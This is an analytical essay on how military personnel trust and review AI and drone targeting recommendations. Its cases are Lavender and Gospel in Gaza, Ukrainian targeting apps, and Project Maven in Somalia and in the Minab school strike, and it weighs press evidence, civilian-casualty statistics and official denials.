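A larger difficulty is that drones and jets may have flown different kinds of missions. If drones more often targeted individuals in villages while jets bombed fighters in open country, drone strikes would harm civilians more often even if their crews were equally careful. The public paragraph doesn't compare similar missions. Drones may also have stayed to film the aftermath, and so recorded casualties that a jet would have missed because it had left.

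Lewis suggests training as an explanation. In a 2013 article that Gregory quotes, he and Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict wrote that drone operators and analysts had limited training in minimising civilian harm. According to The Guardian's *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (2013), Holewinski attributed the jet pilots' better record to their directives and training. If she is right, better directives and training for drone crews could narrow the gap even if they still worked remotely.

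The comparison also classifies strikes by which aircraft fired, but the mistake may have come from whoever was watching. The Uruzgan strike predates the period Lewis studied, but this method would count it as a crewed strike because helicopters fired the missiles. Gregory notes that many conventional strikes relied on drone surveillance. If remote video also misled the crews of other aircraft, Lewis's comparison understates how much the video contributed to errors.

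Results from Pakistan help separate distance from other causes, since the aircraft there were flown remotely throughout. Lewis and Vavrichek used two databases, one by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and one by the New America Foundation, to calculate the share of strikes that killed civilians. They adjusted the second database to count people of unknown status as civilians.

| Period | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America Foundation, adjusted |
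|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 64% | 70% |
| 2008–9 | 34% | 32% |
| From 2010 | about 13% | about 14% |

Distance can't explain a drop to about a fifth of the original rate, but better intelligence, stricter rules, different targets or changes in press reporting might. Despite the drop, CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* found that the strikes in Pakistan harmed civilians more often on average than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. Lewis concludes that people pay too much attention to the aircraft and too little to the process around it, from training and planning to the investigation of past mistakes.

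Zenko and Wolf's *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft* gives an even larger ratio, estimating that drone strikes are roughly 30 times as likely as crewed strikes to kill a civilian. It also says that no wholly reliable or independently verifiable data exist. Neither ratio isolates the effect of distance, but Lewis's finding refutes the claim that drones are safer for civilians simply because they carry precise weapons and good cameras.

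### Strikes that observation stopped

Defenders of drones can reply that disasters lead to inquiries, whereas a strike that a crew wisely calls off usually leaves no public record. According to an article published by the Federalist Society, drones let lawyers, intelligence staff and senior commanders watch the same target, which makes strikes much more likely to follow the law and the rules of engagement.

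The best evidence on this is still the 22 accounts of stopped strikes that Campo collected. They suggest that remote crews can use their time to correct an identification, but they don't show how often crews do so.

Uruzgan also supports part of the defenders' case. The plan to stop the vehicles and look inside was good, and it was possible because the force had been watching them for hours. It failed because the helicopters fired first.

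Long observation is probably most useful when someone spends the time looking for evidence against the identification. The released pages on the Kabul strike mention no attempt to check the Corolla's number plate or establish who was driving, though eight hours would have been long enough to try both. A force could assign one analyst to look for such evidence and require a report before it fires, but even a good analyst might find nothing in time.

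### When software chooses what the viewer sees

In Kabul, a human intelligence warning directed the drones to a white Corolla. Targeting software could start the same process by flagging a car because of its route or its stops. The people watching would then start with a suspicion, and ambiguous sights would affect their judgement in the same way. They might find the suspicion even harder to question, because someone who sees only a machine-learning system's alert may not know which feature of the car triggered it. The Kabul analysts at least knew that the warning concerned a common type of car.

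A remote reviewer who relies on the same video as the software is also a weak check. Suppose the software wrongly identifies 5 of 100 objects as weapons. A reviewer with separate evidence, such as a report from someone nearby, might catch four of the errors, while a reviewer with only the blurred images that the software misclassified might catch one. In either case, the force could truthfully say that a person had checked every target.

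Software might still reduce some of the errors that distance causes. It doesn't get bored, so it could keep searching the edges of a picture while the crew concentrates on a suspect. It could count the people who enter a courtyard and warn the crew if some haven't left. It could keep an analyst's report of a child on every screen until somebody resolves it. But it can't recover detail that the camera never captured, and a crew that relies on it to search the edges may stop looking there.

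Testing whether distance makes people more dependent on AI requires an experiment that varies both distance and AI advice. The ladybug studies varied distance but gave no advice. Holbrook's participants received advice from a robot, but they all judged the same kind of simulated drone images. The Australian gunner task came closer because it varied both the labels and the sharpness of the video, and blur imitates one effect of distance. But in the scenario every gunner was equally far from the checkpoint, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to clear or blurred video.

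A fuller test would randomly place some participants near a staged scene, where they could see and hear it directly, and others at a screen. Half of each group would receive AI advice of realistic accuracy. The extra effect of AI on remote participants is then

(remote errors with AI − remote errors without AI) − (nearby errors with AI − nearby errors without AI).

Suppose AI cuts errors from 20% to 12% among remote participants and from 10% to 8% among those nearby. The reduction is 6 percentage points larger for the remote group, so AI helps them more. But remote participants could still follow wrong advice much more often than the nearby group, because they have less evidence of their own. If the AI is usually right, the overall error rate would not show this, so the researchers would have to report the cases with wrong advice separately.

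## How AI recommendations were reviewed in Gaza and Ukraine

Much of the public evidence on how people checked targeting software in Gaza comes from three press investigations. *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine in April, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Kingsley's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), published by the New York Times in December, drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous, and on dozens of military records. Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, published by The Washington Post three days later, used documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, some of them named. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny that their analysts left the decision to software.

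### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people. A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks people on a target list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family home.

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns the features of known members and searches the rest of the population for those features. Three people told The Washington Post that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones and addresses, could raise a person's score. Somebody then has to choose the cut-off score above which a person becomes a potential target. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said the list of potential targets peaked at 37,000 people and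 grew or shrank as the cut-off moved.

In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by Colonel Yoav, who commanded the AI centre of the IDF's signals-intelligence unit 8200. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. +972 obtained footage and slides of the lecture, but doesn't report that he used the name Lavender.

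The disagreement over Lavender may be partly about terminology. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it to Kingsley as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, and a database can include a column of scores. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. In Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary, the IDF may have intended Lavender for looking up persons of interest, while officers in practice used it to validate targets. An officer who treats an entry as proof rather than a lead does no further checking.

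### The testimony of April 2024

+972's sources said that in earlier wars, an officer who proposed killing someone at home had to cross-check that the person was a senior member of Hamas, and find out where he lived and when he was there. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the armed wing a target, regardless of rank, and the list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

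About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use. From that point, the sources said, officers didn't have to ask why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence, and the army essentially asked them to treat the system's output as an order.

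The only remaining check on identity was for officers to confirm that the target was a man. The armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and got through dozens a day. But the check couldn't catch the error he thought most common, which was that a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

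Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. A reviewer who approves every man approves 98 people, including eight of the ten errors, so *f* is 0.8 in the earlier notation for approval rates. The reviewer has rejected the two women but has hardly checked whether the men are fighters.

Two of the six officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member. B. recalled that the limit dropped to five after the first week and then rose again, while another officer, A., recalled that it was 20 for most of his service. The testimony is also inconsistent on timing. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending at about the time the army gave Lavender its general approval. The six accounts therefore don't establish how many strikes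 followed a 20-second check.

### The denial and the later investigations

The IDF told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm case by case. UPI (2024) reported that IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani also defended the use of Lavender. The directives don't show what officers did in practice, so the testimony could be true even if the rule existed.

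The Post found a much wider range of practice than +972 had, reporting that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times officers had to confirm only that the target was male.

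Kingsley also found that practice varied. Some officers counted a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

In a footnote to their 2026 paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. The footnote cites only the Post's article, which partly supports them. The article reports reviews of up to five hours, so not every officer rushed, but it also describes the male-only check. The two time estimates may also measure different things. B. timed a single check on suspected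 junior members, whereas the Post's range covers buildings as well as people and doesn't show how many reviews were short or long. If the witnesses are truthful, reviews lasting seconds did happen early in the war, but neither investigation shows how common they were.

| Claim | What it rests on | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| An officer spent about 20 seconds per target, to check that it was a man | Anonymous testimony to +972 Magazine; a second anonymous account of male-only checks in The Washington Post, without a time | Directives require an independent examination |
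| Lavender was right about 90% of the time in a sample | Anonymous testimony to +972 Magazine | The IDF has no AI system that predicts who is a terrorist |
| Software ranks people by their likeness to militants | Footage and slides of an officer's lecture, and anonymous testimony | Same denial |
| The army cut the required human corroboration from two items to one | Two anonymous people in The Washington Post | An officer must sign off each recommendation |
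| A listing in Lavender was enough in some units | Three anonymous officers in Kingsley | This was not policy |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike | A military order that the New York Times verified with officers | The rules changed, and remained lawful |
| In 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level target | Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, by name in The Washington Post | None given |

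### Three explanations for a quick approval

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may trust the software too much, or he may have been instructed to accept its output. Or he may know that the target could be misidentified and that neighbours will die, but be working under rules that allow both.

Only the officer who trusts too much shows automation bias in the usual sense, because he could have checked and chose not to. Kahn and colleagues similarly treat over-reliance as human error, unless standing procedures require operators to implement recommendations without critical thinking. An officer following such procedures may have perfectly calibrated trust. For example, he may correctly believe that one target in ten is wrong but still approve all ten because the procedures require it.

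Kahn and colleagues treat two kinds of loose limit as one. The cut-off score governs how many people the software marks by mistake, while the permitted number of civilian deaths governs how many bystanders an officer may knowingly endanger. A limit of 20 bystanders explains why officers bombed a house full of people, but not why they bombed the house of a man who was not a fighter.

Lowering the cut-off can also turn sensible trust into over-trust. B. said that the army attacked at a lower cut-off on days when it didn't have enough targets. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original cut-off and 90% of them are militants, so 2,000 are marked by mistake. Lowering the cut-off adds 10,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants. The list now has 30,000 people, including 6,000 marked by mistake, so its accuracy has fallen to 80%. An officer who still believes the tested figure of 90% now trusts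 the list too much.

The 90% figure may also have been too high because the staff who checked the sample defined a militant too broadly. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". If the checkers used an equally broad definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. The sample of 300 was large enough, since chance would shift the figure by only three or four points either way.

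### Why the testimony cannot separate them

B.'s account fits all three explanations. He said that the system "has proven itself", that officers didn't have to review its assessments, and that the army lowered the threshold when targets ran short. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer, but it is one man's description of his feelings and doesn't show that he would have checked more carefully without the machine.

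The witnesses and the military also have reasons to stress different causes, even if neither is lying. An officer who says he followed orders reduces his own share of the blame, while an army that points to its directives shifts it to officers who ignored them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

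An order to accept the output mostly moves over-trust up the chain of command. According to +972, someone senior decided that one sample justified general approval. Some commanders may not have known that they were relying on software, in which case they couldn't adjust their trust in it. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior leaders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst.

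Time was short, but priorities also seem to have affected how long analysts spent on each target. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, that is more than five hours of labour per bombed target. This figure is crude, because much of that time went into finding targets and into targets that nobody struck. Still, it fits the testimony of an officer who told +972 that analysts' time was worth spending on senior commanders but not on junior militants.

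The evidence for loose limits on civilian harm is the strongest, because it includes military orders and the IDF acknowledges that its rules changed. An order at 1 p.m. on 7 October authorised mid-ranking officers to risk 20 civilians per strike. An order the following night capped the total at 500 civilians a day, and the army removed that cap two days later. The evidence that personnel were ordered to accept AI recommendations is weaker, because it consists of anonymous accounts that the IDF denies. Kingsley found that practice differed between units, which also suggests that there was no single order that everyone obeyed, though local commanders could have given different orders. The evidence that personnel themselves trusted the AI too much is the weakest. In the Israeli experiments described earlier, personnel were if anything warier of software than of human officers, but no superior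 was demanding more targets from them.

Researchers could learn more from internal records than from further interviews. Logs would show how long each officer spent on a target, which files he opened and what he rejected. If officers began checking the raw intelligence the day after they were told to, their earlier haste was probably due to orders. Over-trust would be the better explanation if they had both the time and the instruction to check but still didn't.

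### Estimating who was in the building

Israeli officers relied on software to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and internet use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

Suppose 40 people lived in a building before the war and phone use in the sector has since fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. The model would estimate that 10 people remain, which is within a limit of 20. If displaced relatives have moved in and 40 people are there, the strike endangers twice as many people as the rules allow, and an officer who obeys the limit won't know it. Three officers pointed out that people do cluster in this way in wartime. A soldier told the Post that a similar method did not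 account for children without phones or phones without power.

The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. Human Rights Watch (2024) found, by contrast, that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the IDF's reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, which made it hard for the IDF to find out which view was right. From November 2023, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model.

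Estimates also went out of date. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

### Artillery and drone software in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use software mainly to find Russian equipment and troops and to send their positions to someone who can fire on them. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed the information that was public by September 2024. In Kropyva, which volunteers began developing in 2014, a scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the app sends them to the nearest artillery battery and helps calculate the shot. GIS Arta shares enemy positions in a similar way. Delta, which the defence ministry created with NATO partners, gives commanders a live map they use to decide where to attack. Other programs search drone footage and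 social media for Russian units, including some that seem short of supplies or morale.

Some of the boldest claims come from people with an interest in the software. The chief executive of Palantir, an American data company, said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Nadibaidze and colleagues say that it isn't clear how often forces use Delta or with what results, and that GIS Arta and similar programs may be conventional software with no AI in them.

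A gunner who uses Kropyva relies on the app's calculations and on someone else's identification of the target. The calculations are easy to test by checking whether shells land where the app predicts. The identification comes from a scout or drone crew, and the gunner, several kilometres away, can't see the target himself. According to one report, 90–95% of Ukrainian gunners use the app, which indicates heavy reliance on its calculations but not how often gunners question a target. Nadibaidze and colleagues worked from publications and expert meetings and didn't interview operators, so their review can't show how far crews trust the software's detections or how often they override them.

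Checking an AI recommendation should be easier in Ukraine than in Gaza when the target is a military vehicle. A drone crew can look again at a howitzer that software has marked, but no camera can show whether a man at home belongs to Hamas. This advantage is smaller when the software marks a civilian van or a vehicle that both armies use.

### Speed and jamming

Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote in 2023 that information took 28 seconds to reach its recipient after appearing in Griselda, an AI-based intelligence system. This is a government claim about delivery time, so it isn't comparable with B.'s 20 seconds of review. Fast delivery can improve a check because a crew with a recent position can look in the right place. A truck moving at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly 400 metres in 28 seconds. The money changer's case shows the harm a delay can do. But faster delivery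 becomes dangerous when a force also shortens its review.

Jamming can stop a drone crew from checking an AI recommendation that is still on their screen. Russian state-controlled media describe a system called Bylina that analyses radio signals and works out how best to suppress them. Suppose detection software labels a vehicle as Russian just before interference breaks up the drone's video. The crew can wait, send another drone or act on the label, but they may lose the target if they wait.

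Interference with satellite navigation could cause a less visible error. If a drone misreports its position by 200 metres, the same wrong point may appear on the scout's tablet, the commander's map and the battery's screen. Three people would then agree about the target without anyone having checked it. A soldier could check the position independently by comparing the video with a landmark such as a road junction or a church. Nadibaidze and colleagues give no figures for how often jamming causes such mistakes or how often crews catch them.

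## Maven in US operations, from Somalia to Iran

Few Americans have said publicly how they use the Maven Smart System, whereas several Israeli officers have described working with Lavender. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes relied on AI. The public evidence on Maven consists mainly of figures for its speed, counts of civilian deaths in Somalia and unnamed officials' accounts of a strike on an Iranian school.

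### From drone video to recommended targets

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with computer vision, software that learns to recognise objects from many example images. Google was its technology partner at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) relays reporting by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that the models first learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and that US forces began using them in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* dates Maven's first major deployment to 2022, when Ukrainian forces received a basic version, so the earlier use may have been small or little known.

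At this stage the software marked vehicles and people in images, and a person had to decide what they were doing. That decision mattered in an attack in Syria in October 2019, during a US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

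The software correctly detected a vehicle, but whether the vehicle was hostile was a separate judgement. A commander with troops about 300 metres away might have made the same judgement if a human observer had reported the vehicle. Barisha is therefore weak evidence that anyone trusted AI too much, but it shows that a correct detection can lead to the deaths of civilians whom a less capable system would have overlooked.

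Palantir's Maven Smart System combines such detections with satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it can suggest possible targets, help staff rank them and help plan the strike, down to fuel and munitions. This changes what a user has to trust. An analyst can check whether a frame contains a truck by looking at the frame, but to check whether a compound belongs to an enemy navy and should be struck on the first day of a war, the analyst has to examine the records behind the recommendation, some of which may be years old.

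In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped to identify targets for recent strikes in Iraq. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual US strikes. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the US military accepted in late 2024 that one strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and a 2025 report confirmed the death of one man. Moore's remark doesn't establish what part Maven played in choosing the target where the man died.

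### The work of 2,000 people

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that 20 people using it can do the work of 2,000. Emelia Probasco, who later co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*, reported it in a 2024 Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven in a series of exercises. She compared the corps's targeting staff of about 20 with the roughly 2,000 people who did similar work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

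The comparison is between the numbers of staff needed for the same amount of targeting work. If both groups handled 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, the larger staff would spend an average of 16 hours of labour on each target, and the smaller one just under 10 minutes. The larger staff would have spent some of the extra time copying coordinates between programs and making slides, and cutting that work does no harm. They might have spent the rest reading the file. The staffing ratio can't show how much of each kind of work the software removed.

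The 20 people are part of a much larger workforce. Albergotti describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war, and Palantir employees keep the software running inside Centcom's headquarters. A small team can work quickly partly because others have already done much of the work of identifying targets. If those people made a mistake, a small team has fewer members who might notice it.

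Accuracy should also be easier to measure in an exercise than in a war, because the organisers know where the tanks and decoys are and can count how many targets the staff got wrong. The comparison with 2003 would mean much more if it included that error rate for both groups.

### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

In an interview summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson said that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. One of those models is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds.

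These figures describe capacity. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, so a system that could process 5,000 a day could have handled several times that number. GZERO Media doesn't define "process", which could mean that the software compiled the data on a possible target or that staff took the target through to approval. Higher capacity gives staff more choice if they reject 4,000 of 5,000 candidates, but less time to find mistakes if they approve nearly all of them.

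Albergotti writes that Claude was used to scan and summarise relevant documents. He reports that language models could not yet make targeting decisions, although people who know Palantir's plans expect the models to suggest strategies and perhaps make such decisions in future. Claude's military use was already controversial because of reports that US forces had used it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Albergotti doesn't connect Claude with any particular target in Iran.

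Summarising documents can still affect what a reviewer decides. Suppose ten reports describe a building as a barracks, and an eleventh mentions that someone has painted a football pitch beside it. A summary that leaves out the eleventh report contains no false statement, but it gives the reader no reason to open that report. This would be a kind of omission error that computer vision can't produce. There is no public information on how often it happens in Maven.

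Higher throughput also increases the number of mistakes, even when accuracy stays the same. With an error rate of 2%, 1,000 targets include 20 wrong ones on average, and 5,000 include 100. To keep the average at 20 with 5,000 targets, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

The public accuracy figures are older and measure something narrower. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Arguments for calibrated trust usually use the opposite example, in which the software outperforms the analyst and the danger is ignoring it. An officer who preferred a human analyst to that version of Maven would have shown good judgement.

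The 60% figure can't be applied to the 5,000 targets, though, because it concerns recognising objects in images, the models may have improved since, and staff compare a detection with other intelligence before they recommend a strike. The public doesn't have both an accuracy figure and a speed figure for the same version of the system doing the same job.

### The targeter who clicked "accept"

Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, although the software showed him little about why it had flagged them. Manson told GZERO Media that the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

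This is a rare account of someone who has used the real system, which the surveys of officers and cadets could not offer. It suggests that scepticism expressed in a questionnaire might not last. An officer who answers "strong distrust" at a war college may behave differently after several weeks of seeing the software make sensible suggestions.

But his change of mind could have several explanations. He may have checked the early suggestions, found that they were nearly always correct and reasonably stopped checking so closely. He may have found the pace too fast to do anything but accept them. Or he may have grown used to the software without learning much about its accuracy. His trust clearly exceeded his evidence only in the last case. Accepting a possible target is also different from approving a strike, since other people may review the target later. But unless they know that "accept"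 meant a quick click, they might count it as an independent human check.

His case would be far more informative if it included the measure introduced at the start, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer approves. If supervisors had slipped known errors into his queue, they could have seen whether he caught fewer of them as he came to like the system. Without that measure, his case shows that his reliance grew, but not whether it grew too far.

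### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's models arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The last row of the table is calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
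|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll, because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. The harmful strikes were apparently no deadlier than before. About nine of the earlier 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, with an average of some 2.8 deaths each. About 31 of the later 153 (one in five) did, with an average of 2.5.

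Even the higher share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The gap between one in seven and one in five is about 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 11 points because there were so few strikes in the earlier period. Shabibi's headline finding, that deaths rose after the military introduced AI, is true of these data, but attributing the rise to AI would take much more evidence.

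He doesn't claim that Maven caused it. The Intercept names other factors and accepts that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible" without knowing which strikes used it. He concludes only that there is no evidence for the claim by AI's advocates that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the data can't rule the claim out either. If looser rules alone would have doubled the rate of harm, and better detection held the increase to 50%, the table would look much the same.

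### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike (The Intercept, 2020). *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the changes that year moved approval away from the White House, let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes and reduced the certainty required about civilian casualties. Any of these changes could lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths, even without AI.

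The timing of the escalation also suggests that the rules were a cause. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, dates the escalation to July 2017, five months before the software arrived. Troop numbers also grew, from a few dozen in April 2017 to more than 500 that November. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) gives official counts of 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, a rise of about a third. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) said strikes increased because Somali partners had become more capable, moved faster and gathered information that produced more targets.

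The two-year window before Maven therefore mixes two sets of rules. Airwars could use its own records for a better comparison, by dividing the strikes into three periods:

1. December 2015 to March 2017, with the strict rules and no Maven
2. April to November 2017, with the looser rules and no Maven
3. December 2017 to December 2019, with the looser rules and Maven

If the share of strikes that harmed civilians jumped between the first two periods and then stayed level, the rules would be the better explanation. A jump between the last two would strengthen the case against Maven, although the middle period is short and the numbers would be small.

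Changes in recording are harder to assess. Airwars' count of declared US actions in Somalia rose by 40% after it widened its focus on ground operations and drew on documents released under freedom-of-information law. That would distort the comparison only if it added proportionally more actions to one period than the other. Greater attention from journalists and human rights groups after 2017 could have revealed more deaths. Looser targeting standards may have the opposite effect, by leading officials to count more dead civilians as combatants. The records also keep changing. U.S. Africa Command admitted that a strike in April 2018 had killed two civilians, and later concluded that the strike had probably killed a third person.

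Airwars' own totals also seem inconsistent. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from 37 incidents for the whole campaign, while the new analysis gives at least 104 for just four years of it. Airwars may have revised its records since, or the analysis may include reports that the archived page left out as too weakly supported. Until that is clear, the change between the two periods deserves more weight than the exact totals, provided the analysis counted both in the same way.

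The same archived page gives a far lower official figure of five confirmed civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in The Intercept's article. Palantir answered that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians, but did not address the Somali numbers. AFRICOM denied Amnesty International's 2019 allegations of civilian deaths. According to Stars and Stripes, it also rejected a retired general's statement, quoted by Amnesty, that its standards treated men seen with known al-Shabaab members in certain areas as legitimate targets.

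A similar analysis of the present campaign would be harder because AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The count of airstrikes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) comes from AFRICOM.

The Somali figures are almost useless as evidence about trust because they don't show whether operators believed the detections, ignored them or ever saw them before a strike. Manson reports that first-generation models correctly detected under 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times under 10%, though these rates are not specific to Somalia. Operators who noticed such results would have had good reason to disregard the software. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and she writes that the risks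 of "messing up weren't as high" there. Commanders could decide to test immature software where mistakes would matter least to the military even if they trusted it very little.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports 168 dead. The figures don't conflict, since Bloomberg's is a minimum.

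The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Iranian business listings included the school, so an internet search could have found it.

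Officials told Bloomberg that a US intelligence analyst detected changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a separate New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. These dates are hard to reconcile, because a picture from 2019 should have included the walls and the pitch. Perhaps the imagery was somewhat older, or the school was in the picture and nobody recognised it.

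The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. The administration initially suggested that Iran was responsible, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The mission found that American forces did not take every feasible step to confirm that they were attacking a military site, and it judged this failure to be worse than negligence. It reached the same legal conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

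A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Another senior official said that the United States "does not target civilians". That statement doesn't address the mission's finding, which concerns a failure to check what the building was.

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered an investigation in March. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. A Pentagon official said then that the inquiry was continuing and there were no updates. The report does not seem to have been published by early December.

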